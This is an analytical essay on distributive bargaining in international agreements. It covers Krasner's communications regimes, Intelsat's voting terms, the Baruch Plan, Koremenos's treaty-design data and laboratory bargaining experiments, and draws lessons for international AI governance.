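Governments have bargained over communications technology since the telegraph. In 1991 Stephen Krasner argued that the outcomes depended mainly on their relative power. In his account, governments could see which arrangements would benefit everyone, but they disagreed about which point on the Pareto frontier to choose. He used this history to criticise the usual explanation of international institutions, which is that states build them to reach mutually beneficial deals they would otherwise miss because they lack information or cannot monitor each other.

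Krasner compared four fields. States never established a regime (an agreed set of principles, rules and procedures) for radio and television broadcasting or for remote sensing (observing the Earth from satellites), but they did for allocating the radio spectrum and for telecommunications such as telephone calls. Krasner argued that in broadcasting and remote sensing, power was very unequal and states disagreed on basic principles, so powerful states did as they pleased.

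The inequality comes partly from physics. A broadcaster can reach listeners across a border without their government's help, and that government can only try to jam the signal. A country can do even less to stop a satellite from photographing it. The Soviet bloc and many developing countries spent years lobbying for a rule that would require their consent before anyone collected or released images of their territory. Issues in Science and Technology's *Commercial Satellite Imagery Comes of Age* recounts that the principles the UN General Assembly adopted in 1986 did not mention prior consent and gave the photographed country only a right of access to the data.

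Suppose state A, which has satellites, gets 10 from photographing state B freely and 7 if it has to ask permission, while B gets 2 in the first case and 6 in the second. A permission rule would raise the total from 12 to 13, but A would refuse it unless B paid at least 3. Without that payment, both outcomes are on the Pareto frontier and A already has the one it prefers. In the stalemates in Fearon's model, each side loses something every year that the talks continue, but here A loses nothing by having no agreement, so it has no reason to bargain.

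Two radio stations that transmit on the same frequency drown each other out. Any state with a transmitter can spoil a frequency for everyone else, so even a powerful state needs the others to accept an allocation. An international telephone call needs equipment and permission in both countries. In both fields, every state preferred some common rule to none, and Krasner found that power was spread more evenly.

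The rules changed when new technologies changed what states wanted and what they could get. Before the 1970s, governments argued little about the radio spectrum because they mainly wanted to avoid interference. Then satellites made good frequencies and orbital positions scarce. Developing countries wanted some reserved for them until they could afford to use them, while countries that already had satellites preferred to assign them as the need arose. Telecommunications rules changed for similar reasons in the 1980s. Krasner concluded that the earlier institutions had not constrained states much once the distribution of power shifted. Keohane later attributed more influence to institutions.

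An argument of this kind is circular if the only evidence that a state was powerful is that it got its way. In communications, power can often be measured separately, by whether a state could block or spoil what the others wanted to do. It is harder to decide what counts as "no regime". The 1986 principles, for example, could be called a regime written to suit the states with satellites. Sundahl, in *Information Warfare*, holds that international law requires the receiving state's consent for television beamed directly from satellites to homes. The General Assembly adopted principles to that effect in 1982, over the objections of the United States and several allies. If Sundahl is right, the weaker states won a rule in one of the two fields where Krasner found none, although it may not have constrained the main broadcasting powers much, since they opposed it.

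Communications agreements are useful for studying disputes over terms because cheating is seldom the main worry. A state that broke a frequency plan would usually suffer interference itself. This makes the cases easier to interpret but less like an agreement to limit AI, where a state could gain a great deal by cheating in secret.

### How the United States set the terms of Intelsat

The bargaining over communications satellites left unusually detailed records. Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, owned and ran the first global satellite network. Its members changed its form once, so researchers can compare two sets of terms for the same project.

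Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) traces Intelsat to the space race. Two days after Yuri Gagarin's flight in April 1961, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win. He accepted two answers, a moon landing and a global satellite system. In August 1962 Congress passed a law providing for a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), to build the satellite system with other countries.

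The United States could have built the satellite system alone. Comsat raised $200 million from investors in June 1964 and had ordered the first satellite before any other country signed. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, then realised they did not have the technology. They did have undersea cables, and planned to lay many more. The telephone company AT&T handled nearly all the international calls that began in the United States. The US government pressed it to tell its European partners that it would choose satellites over new cables wherever either was practicable. This weakened the Europeans' outside option before the two sides had settled any terms.

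The United States still needed other countries. They had to build ground stations or let American companies build them, and an international body with one vote per state controlled the radio frequencies. The US government also hoped to win over developing countries, and imposing a system would have been poor propaganda. Both sides could therefore gain from an agreement, even though the United States had a much better alternative if talks failed.

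The American negotiators left the UN and the developing countries out of the talks because they expected both to favour one vote per state, and because they feared that the Soviet Union would stall any talks held at the UN. When the European governments decided to negotiate as a bloc, the Americans insisted on inviting Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight.

The voting formula also favoured the United States. Votes depended on expected use of the system, which the parties estimated from international telephone traffic. The estimate also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which added traffic with Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico to the American total. Forethought gives the resulting US share as 60.1 per cent, but it was probably about 61. The agreement let newcomers take up to 17 per cent of the votes and reduced the founders' shares in proportion. A US share of 61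 per cent could therefore fall only to 50.6, which is close to the minimum of 50.5 that Forethought reports. A share of 60.1 per cent could have fallen to 49.9, which is less than a majority.

In return, the 1964 agreement, printed in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave the other members a say in major decisions. An ordinary decision needed only a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could pass one alone if enough other members attended to make a quorum. For fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts and launches, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5 points. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 points between them, so even with their support the United States needed some European votes.

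If the members were still deadlocked after sixty days, the margin fell to 8.5 on some of these matters, which was exactly the combined share of the three counterweight countries. On those matters, a united Europe could delay a decision but not prevent it. The treaty allowed the lower margin only in the first two phases of the project, up to basic global coverage, so Europe could still block later plans. The lower margin would also have become harder to reach as membership grew. Once newcomers had taken their full 17 per cent, the three countries' combined share would have fallen to about 7.1, and the United States would have needed another partner.

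Forethought notes that the members took most decisions unanimously. The voting rules may still have affected those decisions, since a government that knows it will lose a vote has little reason to ask for one.

### Comsat as shareholder and manager

The 1964 agreement let each government either sign the commercial part itself or name a communications company, public or private, to do so. The US government named Comsat, so a company held the American votes and was a party to the agreement in a way that AI developers today are not. In a booklet for its fifteenth anniversary, COMSAT (1978) described itself as a privately owned corporation with a mandate to set up the system as quickly as practicable. The President appointed three of its fifteen directors, while telephone and telegraph carriers and the investing public had six each.

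The same agreement made Comsat the manager of the whole system. Comsat ran the design, construction and operation of the satellites under policies set by a committee on which it had most of the votes. The other members had some protection, because contracts and Comsat's management fee both needed the extra 12.5 points. But the manager prepares the options a committee votes on, and the other members had no staff in Intelsat to prepare alternatives.

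European governments wanted contracts for their own aerospace companies. Under the agreement, contracts went to the bidders offering the best equipment at the best price. Comsat and the committee had to spread the work roughly in line with members' quotas only when bids were comparable. The quota rule therefore helped countries whose firms could already match American bids, which few could do in 1964.

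The choice of satellite affected who would benefit. AT&T had been planning a system of satellites in medium orbits. It would have been quicker to build, but it needed many satellites and expensive ground stations, and would have served mainly the busy routes between rich countries. The US government wanted satellites in geostationary orbit, which stay above one point on the Earth and need simpler ground stations. These better suited poor countries, the American military and the government's propaganda aims, and Intelsat adopted them. Wasserman (1979), in *Satellite communications*, argues more generally that conflict and negotiation among states and companies determined which possible versions of the technology were built. A technical committee's choice between AI safety tests could likewise favor some companies over others.

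### What the other members won in 1971

The Europeans accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The 1964 agreement required the committee to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the US government then had to call a conference. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans thought they would bargain from a better position later. The Americans tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

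If the conference failed, the interim agreement would continue. This gave the United States a strong position, because the existing terms suited it and it could wait. It had also prepared early. *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers* includes an American contribution on the permanent arrangements dated October 1967, more than sixteen months before the conference opened in February 1969. The first round of proposals was too large to settle, so the members set up a committee to reduce it. Japan and Australia, two of the countries that Washington had brought in to balance Europe, then drafted a compromise that let the talks move forward. The conference agreed on a text in May 1971.

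The permanent agreement appears in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). It came into force on 12 February 1973, three years after the parties' target. The table compares its terms with the interim ones, using Forethought's figures for the cap on American votes and the change of manager.

| Part of the form | Interim agreement, 1964 | Permanent agreement, in force 1973 |
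|---|---|---|
| US share of votes | About 61 per cent at first, and always a majority | No more than 40 per cent, whatever its use |
| Basis of each member's share | Quotas estimated in advance | Actual use of the satellites |
| Manager | Comsat | Intelsat itself, after a transition ending in 1979 |
| Body with one vote per state | None | Assembly of Parties |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed under a set procedure |

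The other members gained a lot. The United States could no longer pass ordinary decisions alone, Comsat lost its job as manager, and Europe gained a legal route to a system of its own, which the United States had opposed. The American share would probably have fallen somewhat anyway once votes depended on actual use and other countries used the satellites more. But the 40 per cent cap was a real concession, because it applied even if American use was higher.

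The dates only loosely fit the obvious explanation, that the others' outside options had improved. France and Germany did not launch their own communications satellite until 1974, and they used an American rocket. Europe had no launcher until Ariane in 1979. In 1971 the Europeans still could not have left and built a rival network, so at most the expectation of a better alternative helped them.

Votes on later decisions also mattered less to the United States by 1969. It had given up long-term influence to control the first decisions, above all the choice of satellite, and Intelsat had by then chosen geostationary satellites and reached every continent. The conference procedure also helped the other members, since changes to the unresolved parts of the text needed a two-thirds majority and dozens of governments were now taking part. According to Katkin's *Communication Breakdown*, eighty-five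 nations formed the permanent organisation.

The permanent agreement could take effect only if two-thirds of the interim members approved it and those members together held at least two-thirds of the quotas. The United States held more than half of the quotas, so it could have blocked the agreement. It accepted the terms, which were better for it than a breakdown in negotiations with the countries whose goodwill had been one of its reasons for starting the project.

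In 1964, when one side had almost all the alternatives, governments signed an agreement within two years of starting discussions in late 1962. The second round took more than two years to produce a text and almost two more to bring it into force. The satellites kept working in the meantime, so delay did the members little harm. This fits Fearon's model of bargaining as a war of attrition, in which states hold out longer when waiting does them less harm, although having more parties would also have slowed the talks.

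Competitors later did what the Europeans could not do in 1964. Cowhey and Aronson's *The Great Satellite Shootout* describes how would-be rivals led by Orion, a company with no satellites and no known customers, attacked Intelsat's position from March 1983. The US government allowed competition from 1984, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. By then fibre-optic cables carried much of its traffic, and the end of the Cold War had removed Washington's main political reason for supporting Intelsat.

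### Intelsat as a model for AI

Forethought considers Intelsat a valuable addition to the Manhattan Project and CERN as precedents for an international AI project, because communications satellites were mainly a commercial technology that also mattered strategically. It does not claim that Intelsat is clearly a better precedent than the other two. It treats early Intelsat as proof that such a project is feasible and can leave both the leader and its allies better off than if the leader had acted alone. The leader had control through weighted votes, while its allies got access to inventions and technical data, a return on their investment and some say over important decisions.

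It also draws a lesson about speed from Intelsat, where a small group signed an interim agreement and left the hardest questions for later, and the network covered every continent within five years. Forethought's design for an AI consortium follows this model closely. It would give the United States 52 per cent of votes, slightly above the lowest share the country could have held under Intelsat's interim terms.

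The promise to renegotiate may not work as well for AI. The Europeans valued it because they expected to catch up. If AI speeds up AI research, the leader's advantage could grow during the interim period, and the followers would then renegotiate from a weaker position than they started in. They would have reason to demand permanent guarantees at the outset, which would use up most of the time an interim agreement is meant to save. Forethought itself notes that a leader with a growing lead would be less willing to trade later influence for early control.

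The United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites. In 1964 it led in almost every part of satellite technology, but in AI it relies on TSMC in Taiwan to make advanced chips and on ASML in the Netherlands for the machines that make them. Forethought concludes that this dependence would make a deal more attractive to the United States but could also slow the talks, since allies with more bargaining power may hold out for better terms.

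Military uses are a more serious obstacle. Armed forces built their own satellite systems alongside Intelsat, and American export rules still made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from them. Separating civilian from military AI would be much harder, because the same model can serve both. Forethought suggests giving full access only to a small group of close allies. It also points out that by the 1960s governments had decades of experience with telecommunications and had funded much of the satellite research, whereas private companies lead in AI.

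Intelsat also had little to enforce. A member could not have hidden an extra satellite, and in the first years it would have needed an American rocket to launch one. A consortium that banned its members from training advanced AI elsewhere, by contrast, would need to detect hidden training. Intelsat is therefore decent evidence about how leaders and followers divide votes, access and contracts, but almost no evidence about whether they would keep a promise to stop competing.

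Intelsat also did not have to include the leader's main rival. The Soviet Union started its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971, and it stayed small. Most Soviet long-distance communication was domestic, so the country had little use for a global network. China has far more reason to build advanced AI than the Soviet Union had to build a global satellite network, whether or not a Western consortium invites it to join.

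### The order of steps in the Baruch Plan

The United States tried to include the Soviet Union, its main rival, when it proposed international control of nuclear energy in 1946. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study this attempt for lessons about later technologies. Stalin had agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission in December 1945. At the time, the United States had the only atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union was trying to build one.

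The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an official American report of March 1946, proposed an international authority that would own all uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The consultants who drafted it, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, thought that inspecting national plants would not be enough. They also wanted the authority to spread its plants across countries so that no state would have a large advantage if the scheme collapsed. In bargaining terms, they tried to equalise what each side would have after a breakdown.

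President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan, largely because Congress would accept him. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the commission that it faced a choice "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He had changed the report considerably. Under his version, private industry would keep most mining and refining, and violators would face swift punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the original report as relying on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment.

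The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a different plan five days later. It would ban atomic weapons and require states to destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would still apply.

Each plan required the other side to move first. Baruch's would have begun with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would have given up its bombs only at the end. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could abandon the process after learning what it wanted and before giving up much. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, made the same criticism at the time, saying that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the plan required it to show both before the Americans decided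 whether to go on playing. *Pravda* asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the process. Gromyko's plan would have removed the American arsenal before anyone had good evidence about the Soviet programme.

Some invented numbers show why the order mattered. Suppose an uncontrolled arms race is worth 0 to each side and complete international control is worth 10. If the process collapses halfway under the American order, the United States has gained information worth 3 and the Soviet Union has lost 3. If it collapses halfway under the Soviet order, the United States has given up its bombs, so it loses 6 and the Soviet Union gains 6. The table gives the expected payoffs, with the United States first.

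| Chance that both sides finish the process | American order | Soviet order |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| 50 per cent | 6.5, 3.5 | 2, 8 |
| 30 per cent | 5.1, 0.9 | −1.2, 7.2 |
| 20 per cent | 4.4, −0.4 | −2.8, 6.8 |

If both sides are sure the process will finish, they have no reason to argue about the order. If they put the chance at 50 per cent, each prefers either order to an arms race but wants its own, so they have a distributive dispute. At 30 per cent, only the American order is acceptable to both, and at 20 per cent neither is. Distrust therefore creates the dispute over terms, but severe distrust leaves no deal to bargain over.

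If the two sides took turns making smaller concessions, each would have less to lose at any one time. An earlier American proposal had moved slightly in this direction by letting one stage begin before the previous one was complete. But some concessions are hard to divide. If the Soviet Union revealed where its nuclear plants were, it could not take the information back, and it feared that the United States would use the locations to bomb the plants.

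### The veto and the case for distrust

Baruch concentrated on the veto, although it was probably worth little to either side. If a major power broke the agreement, the only serious penalty would be war, and no Security Council vote could prevent other states from starting one. The Soviet government still had reason to worry. The United States and its allies dominated the UN, and a Soviet physicist who advised the delegation expected any international control body to be American in practice. Giving up the veto would have meant accepting the results of majority votes that Moscow expected to lose.

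The commission voted on the American plan in December 1946. Ten members supported it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone took as a refusal. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

Zaidi and Dafoe think that the talks would have failed even if one government had accepted the other's order of steps. By the middle of 1946 the American government had given up whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. The Soviet government also wanted a propaganda victory, along with any information it could get about the American programme. These were not serious talks in Fearon's sense, and the terms each side proposed may be better evidence of how it wanted to look than of what it would have accepted.

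The two governments had good reasons for their growing distrust. They were in conflict over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran, and the Americans had discovered Soviet atomic spying. Inspections raised the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, because Stalin would probably have seen any inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States as a threat to his rule.

Distrust is only part of the explanation, because the American and Soviet governments also thought they could do well without an agreement. Many American officials believed that their nuclear monopoly gave them diplomatic power and would last for years. In one war plan, planners assumed that it would probably last until 1956. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought that the Soviet Union lacked both the industry and the uranium to catch up quickly. Stalin thought that he could catch up or make do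 with larger conventional forces. If each side overestimates how well it would do without an agreement, the two can together expect more than an agreement would produce. No division will then satisfy both, even if an agreement would in fact have left both better off.

The best evidence against a purely distributive explanation is that Stalin seems to have wanted the bomb whatever the terms. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. That is a late recollection from a loyal official, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones, but it is consistent with other evidence about Stalin's behaviour after August 1945. The order of steps is therefore better evidence of how each government wanted to divide the gain than of why there was no agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe still leave some room for the distributive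 explanation. They include equal nuclear and conventional strength among the few changes that might have made a deal possible, because the two sides could then have found a symmetrical bargain more easily.

### What three cases can settle

In the Intelsat negotiations, governments chose the participants, the voting formula and the duration with the later division of gains in mind. The Europeans won their concessions before they could launch a satellite, which is evidence against the simplest version of the outside-option argument. A comparison of signed treaties would have missed this sequence, which a detailed case study can show.

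Historical cases cannot show how often disputes over terms prevent agreements. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the Baruch Plan as a single observation that one large shock could have changed, and advise readers to learn from the decisions within it rather than the outcome. The same applies to Intelsat, which might have gone differently if AT&T had launched its own network a few years earlier.

The way writers choose cases makes generalising even riskier. Forethought was looking for a workable model and chose a project that had met its aims, so Intelsat's success is weak evidence of how such projects usually turn out. Zaidi and Dafoe chose a failure because it resembled the problem of controlling AI. Krasner's cases are the most useful for explaining outcomes because he compared fields with and without regimes, but all four fields were in communications, where states had little reason to cheat secretly.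 Historians also study talks that left records. To estimate how often disputes over terms are the main obstacle, researchers would need a sample that included agreements governments considered but dropped before anyone called a conference.

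## Statistical studies of treaties and their design

Treaty databases cover hundreds of agreements, so researchers can check whether disputes over terms tend to go with particular designs. Much of this work builds on a project that Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal introduced in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001). They assumed that states design institutions to solve particular problems, so agreements that address similar problems should have similar designs.

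They described each design by five features. Membership is who may join, and scope is which issues the agreement covers. Centralization is how much a single body handles tasks such as collecting information or judging disputes. Control is how members make collective decisions, mainly through voting rules. Flexibility is how the agreement can be adjusted to new circumstances. For example, an escape clause lets a member suspend an obligation in an emergency, and an expiry date forces members to renegotiate.

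One of the problems that shape these features is what Koremenos and her co-authors call the distribution problem, which is the bargaining problem that Fearon described. It gets worse the more strongly states prefer different agreements, and is worst when one state's gain is another's loss. They distinguished it from uncertainty. Canada and the United States have a distribution problem when they divide a known catch of salmon. When Japan and the United States research missile defence together and share the findings equally, they don't know what they will find, but they have no distribution problem.

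### How distribution problems should affect design

Three of the project's sixteen conjectures are that states will admit more members, cover more issues and make the agreement more flexible as the distribution problem gets worse. Koremenos and colleagues used the word "conjectures" because they had not derived the claims formally, though formal models support several close variants.

Having more members makes cooperation easier in two ways. If only two states cooperate, each may worry that the other will gain more, but in a larger group a state that falls behind one member may pull ahead of another. A larger group also has more possible trades, so a state can offset a bad deal with one partner by making a good one with another. Neither effect would help much with frontier AI, because adding a dozen smaller members would not make the United States less worried about China's gains.

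Adding issues to a negotiation can help when states that lose on one issue gain on another. Suppose state A would gain 8 from a rule on inspecting AI laboratories and state B would lose 3, while B would gain 6 from the opening of A's market to B's AI companies and A would lose 2. B would reject the inspection rule by itself, and A would reject the market opening. If they adopt both, A gains 6 and B gains 3. B may still hold out for a wider opening, because linking the issues doesn't settle how to divide the gains. McKibben (2008), in *The Effects of Issue Linkage on State Bargaining Strategies*, calls such arrangements "offsetting distributional patterns" and studies whether they lead states to bargain more cooperatively.

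*All or Nothing* (Urpelainen 2009) explains why some disputes need this kind of trade more than others. In its example, half of a disputed asset is worth only a quarter as much as the whole. An even split gives each state a quarter of the full value, but tossing a coin for the whole asset gives each state half on average. Product standards can be like this, because a blend of two national designs may work worse than either. A coin toss works only if the loser accepts the result, so states may prefer to let each side have its way on a different issue.

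Linking issues also has drawbacks. The talks take longer, each party has more opportunities to hold up the deal, and a failure on one issue can cause the others to fail. Urpelainen proved that linkage cannot leave either state worse off when only two are bargaining. When more states are involved, linkage can leave some of them worse off unless conditions such as a unanimity rule protect them. For example, two states might trade votes in a way that harms a third.

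The conjecture about flexibility is a response to Fearon's argument that states bargain harder over terms that will bind them for longer. Koremenos and her co-authors cite a model in which, under certain conditions, a series of short agreements gives states enough reason to comply without the hard bargaining that a single long agreement would cause. But each renegotiation is another chance to hold out, and renegotiating is harder with more members. Commodity agreements among about forty countries are renegotiated much less often than monetary agreements among the G7.

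Koremenos and her co-authors dropped a conjecture that states would demand more power to block decisions when distribution problems were severe. They thought that states wanted vetoes because they were uncertain who would gain, and that states could deal with known gains and losses in other ways. But the project's case studies strongly supported the conjecture. This suggests that states in an AI agency might insist on vetoes even if everyone could predict how its decisions would affect them.

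Some of the project's conjectures conflict. States with strong incentives to cheat are expected to restrict membership, because cooperation is harder to sustain in large groups, while states facing a distribution problem are expected to include more members. Koremenos and her co-authors suggested that states facing both problems could keep the group small and widen its agenda. For AI, that would mean a few leading states bargaining over chips and market access together with limits on training.

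The project provides less information about which states get their way. It treats a treaty's design as the joint product of states pursuing their interests and deliberately leaves out the bargaining that produced it. The text of a treaty does not show whether a state received a large share of the votes as a fair return for a large contribution or because it was strong enough to demand them, as in Gruber's account.

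### Koremenos's sample of treaties

To test ideas like these, Koremenos drew a random sample of treaties from the United Nations Treaty Series, which then contained more than 50,000 agreements (Koremenos 2009, *The Continent of International Law*). She listed the treaties filed under certain headings in economics, the environment, human rights and security, and put them in random order. She then went through the list and excluded several kinds, including agreements between a state and an international organisation and those too vague to check whether the parties were complying.

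One team of coders answered more than 500 questions about the text of each treaty. Two people coded each treaty independently and, on average, disagreed on about 4 per cent of the quantitative questions. A separate team decided which cooperation problems the states had faced, using background research and the treaty's substantive aims but not procedural terms such as duration. Otherwise, a coder who had just read an expiry date might be quicker to conclude that the states had been uncertain about the future.

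The table gives the percentage of treaties with each of three problems in the 2009 version of the data. A treaty could have more than one of them.

| Issue area | Number of treaties | Distribution problem | Incentives to cheat | Uncertainty about consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 71 | 14 | 29 | 80 |
| Environment | 25 | 24 | 20 | 48 |
| Human rights | 24 | 67 | 30 | 43 |
| Security | 25 | 32 | 24 | 68 |
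| All | 145 | 28 | 27 | 66 |

Distribution problems were therefore about as common as incentives to cheat. However, they appeared in only forty treaties, sixteen of them on human rights. Only eight were security treaties, which most resemble an agreement to limit AI, and that is too few to show which designs work best.

By 2016 the sample had grown to 234 treaties. Koremenos (2016) reports in *(Re)discovering the continent* that the typical treaty lasts for a fixed term. More than 80 per cent of the economic treaties do, compared with just over half of the environmental ones. About 19 per cent of all the treaties have an escape clause and 70 per cent let members withdraw. Because 96 per cent have some form of flexibility, the kind a treaty has is more informative than whether it has any.

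Koremenos found that states were more likely to choose a fixed term when they were more averse to risk and more uncertain about an agreement's consequences, by which she mainly meant who would gain from it. This is good evidence that states use temporary terms when nobody can predict the winners. It is weaker evidence for the conjecture about distribution, in which states know who will win and disagree for that reason. A fixed term can itself be a distributive issue, as it was in the talks on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed with the states without nuclear weapons over the treaty's duration, and eventually compromised by accepting a limited one.

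About half of the treaties say how members should settle disputes. The share is below a third for environmental treaties and about twice that for human rights treaties. Koremenos found such provisions more often where states faced uncertainty, had incentives to cheat or might be tempted to go back on their commitments later. Distribution problems are not among these conditions, which fits the theory, because states that have settled on a common standard have little need for a court. A tribunal might help keep an AI agreement in force, but it would not help governments choose between an inspectorate and a consortium.

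Vague wording may be more useful for that purpose. Human rights treaties are less precise than economic ones, and 32 per cent of them had reservations when they took effect, compared with 1 per cent of economic treaties. (A reservation is a state's declaration that part of a treaty will not apply to it, or will apply differently.) Koremenos (2012), in *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy*, considered whether distribution problems help explain both patterns. In the talks on the American Convention on Human Rights, for example, governments argued at length about the right to life, then settled the matter by adding "in general" before "from the moment of conception".

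In the book, Koremenos reports that once she accounts for the problems states face, human rights treaties are no vaguer than others and no more likely to have reservations. A vague AI agreement may therefore be a real compromise between governments that expect to be bound by it. Governments could leave "accountability" undefined and still cooperate, but a limit on training is of little use if the parties can't tell whether a training run breaks it.

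Koremenos also found that treaties between states of very unequal power often give members unequal roles in monitoring or punishment, but that weighted votes are uncommon. A leading AI state might therefore find it easier to get inspection rules that favour it than the majority of votes that Forethought proposes for the United States. This comparison is tentative because the average treaty creates no intergovernmental body in which members could vote.

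### Testing the shadow of the future

Fearon's claim that patience makes bargaining harder is difficult to test with these data because treaty texts do not record how long the parties held out. The Rational Design project mostly avoided the issue by assuming that states usually care enough about the future to cooperate. Bearce, Floros and McKibben (2009) return to it in *The Shadow of the Future and International Bargaining*. They use a framework with three phases instead of Fearon's two, and treat whether bargaining occurs as a separate outcome.

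Patience could affect this outcome and the length of the talks differently. In Fearon's model, patience gives states more reason to start serious talks but makes them hold out longer. Researchers who counted how often talks began might conclude that patience helps cooperation, while others who timed the talks might conclude that it hurts, and both could be right. A full test would need both measures, data on talks that failed, and evidence from outside the talks of how much governments cared about the future.

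Laboratory researchers can avoid the last difficulty by setting the value of the future themselves. *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) models rivals who cannot make a binding agreement about arms and whose later positions depend heavily on whether they fight or settle. The model predicts more conflict as the future becomes more important, and participants in the paper's experiment behaved as predicted.

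The experiment supports the general point that caring more about the future can make cooperation less likely. It is only indirect evidence for Fearon's model, where states wait for better terms instead of fighting. The situation it tests is closer to that of a government that expects the winner of an AI race to keep its advantage than to that of two governments arguing over votes in an agency.

### Agreements that are missing from the data

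Koremenos's sample contains only treaties that states managed to conclude. An appendix to her book discusses this problem and considers what more than fifty years of failed cooperation between the United States and Cuba implies for such data. If the worst disputes over terms prevent treaties altogether, distribution problems occur in a larger share of attempted agreements than the 28 per cent found among concluded ones.

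The missing cases also make it hard to tell whether a design works. In both rows of this invented example, 100 pairs of states disagree about terms, and 20 pairs sign a treaty. Fifteen of those treaties are temporary.

| | Pairs that try for temporary terms | Pairs that try for permanent terms |
|---|---|---|
| **Temporary terms help** | 15 of 50 sign | 5 of 50 sign |
| **Temporary terms make no difference** | 15 of 75 sign | 5 of 25 sign |

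In the top row, temporary terms raise the chance of success from 10 to 30 per cent. In the bottom row, the chance is 20 per cent either way, but more pairs tried for temporary terms than for permanent ones. A researcher with only the signed treaties would see the same 15 temporary and 5 permanent ones in both cases. Koremenos's data can therefore show which designs states choose when they succeed, but not whether temporary terms would help a deadlocked AI negotiation succeed.

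Coders also have to infer the problem a treaty's negotiators faced from the finished text. Koremenos acknowledges this and sees no way around it for a random sample, since many negotiators left no record of their aims. The inference depends heavily on the coder's judgement, as with a 1974 agreement between Denmark and Sweden on pollution in the Øresund, the strait between them. The coders recorded uncertainty, incentives to cheat and the harm that each country's waste did to the other, but no distribution problem, although they noted that later decisions under the agreement could change each country's costs and benefits. Another coder might reasonably have seen a dispute over who should pay. COIL's *Data Files*, the public archive of Koremenos's project, make such disagreements easier to check by including the data, the coding instructions and selected justifications.

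The sampling rules exclude many agreements that resemble the ones governments discuss for AI. The United Nations series does not cover informal cooperation such as that of the G7. Koremenos's own rules exclude inspection agreements between a single state and the IAEA, and declarations too vague to check. She drew treaties only from the headings she had chosen, so a treaty filed solely under another heading, such as telecommunications, could not enter the sample.

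Companies are also nearly absent from the treaty data. Of 142 treaties in the 2009 data, 61 gave rights or duties to some body other than a state, usually an existing international organisation, and only about five of those mentioned private firms. In the Øresund case, the coders noted that industry might ignore rules that its government wanted to enforce. This treats companies as a compliance problem, but AI developers can also affect the terms of an agreement. A sample with hardly any treaties that give firms a formal role cannot show how a few leading firms affect bargaining.

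Urpelainen's study of chemical regulation offers a closer comparison. The United States and Europe tried to align their testing rules through the OECD. They agreed to accept each other's test data, but not each other's procedures for companies to give notice that they were making or selling a chemical. After dozens of interviews with regulators and industry representatives, Urpelainen attributed the difference to domestic rules. He found that agreement was easier where national systems were still compatible or easy to change, and slow where each side had already built its regulations around its own approach.

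His explanation suggests that governments should agree on common tests for AI models before each builds its own licensing system around different ones. But this is only one case, and chemical tests may stay useful for longer than AI tests. An early agreement that fixed particular AI tests could leave governments with obsolete ones, so it may be safer to agree on how to accept each other's results and leave the tests open to revision.

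## Experiments with people and language models

Treaty data leave out failed talks. Researchers can count failures in the laboratory because they decide what the players bargain over, what each player knows and what happens if the players do not agree.

### Rival ideas of a fair split

*Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) describes an early test of Nash's rule by Nydegger and Owen, who had 30 pairs of undergraduates bargain face to face. Ten pairs divided a dollar, and all of them split it evenly. Another ten pairs divided a dollar with one player limited to at most 60 cents, and they also split it evenly, as Nash's rule predicts.

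The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, each worth 1 cent to one player and 2 cents to the other. Nash's rule does not depend on the units in which players measure their gains, so it gives each player 30 chips, worth 30 cents to the first and 60 cents to the second. All ten pairs instead agreed on 40 chips for the first player and 20 for the second so that each got 40 cents, although this gave them 10 cents less in total.

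This result is not quite a fair test of Nash's theory. The theory depends on how much people value outcomes, including how they feel about risk, but the experimenters could observe only money. In a 1979 experiment, Roth and Malouf avoided this problem by having pairs of players divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave a player a 1 per cent chance of winning their own cash prize, and a pair that failed to agree got nothing. Since each player could only win or lose, attitudes to risk should not have mattered, and Nash's rule predicts 50 tickets each whatever the prizes are. The players typed messages to each other from separate terminals and did not know who their opponents were.

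In one game, the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75. The eight pairs in which players knew only their own prize divided the tickets almost evenly. In the eleven pairs in which both players knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got about 67 tickets on average. Roth (1986) explains in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* that agreements clustered around two focal points rather than around this average. The focal points were 50 tickets each and the split that gave both players the same expected winnings.

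Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, tested whose knowledge produced this effect. They used prizes of $20 and $5, which made the two focal points very different.

| Tickets for the $20 player and the $5 player | Expected winnings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | $10 and $2.50 | $12.50 |
| 20 and 80 | $4 and $4 | $8 |

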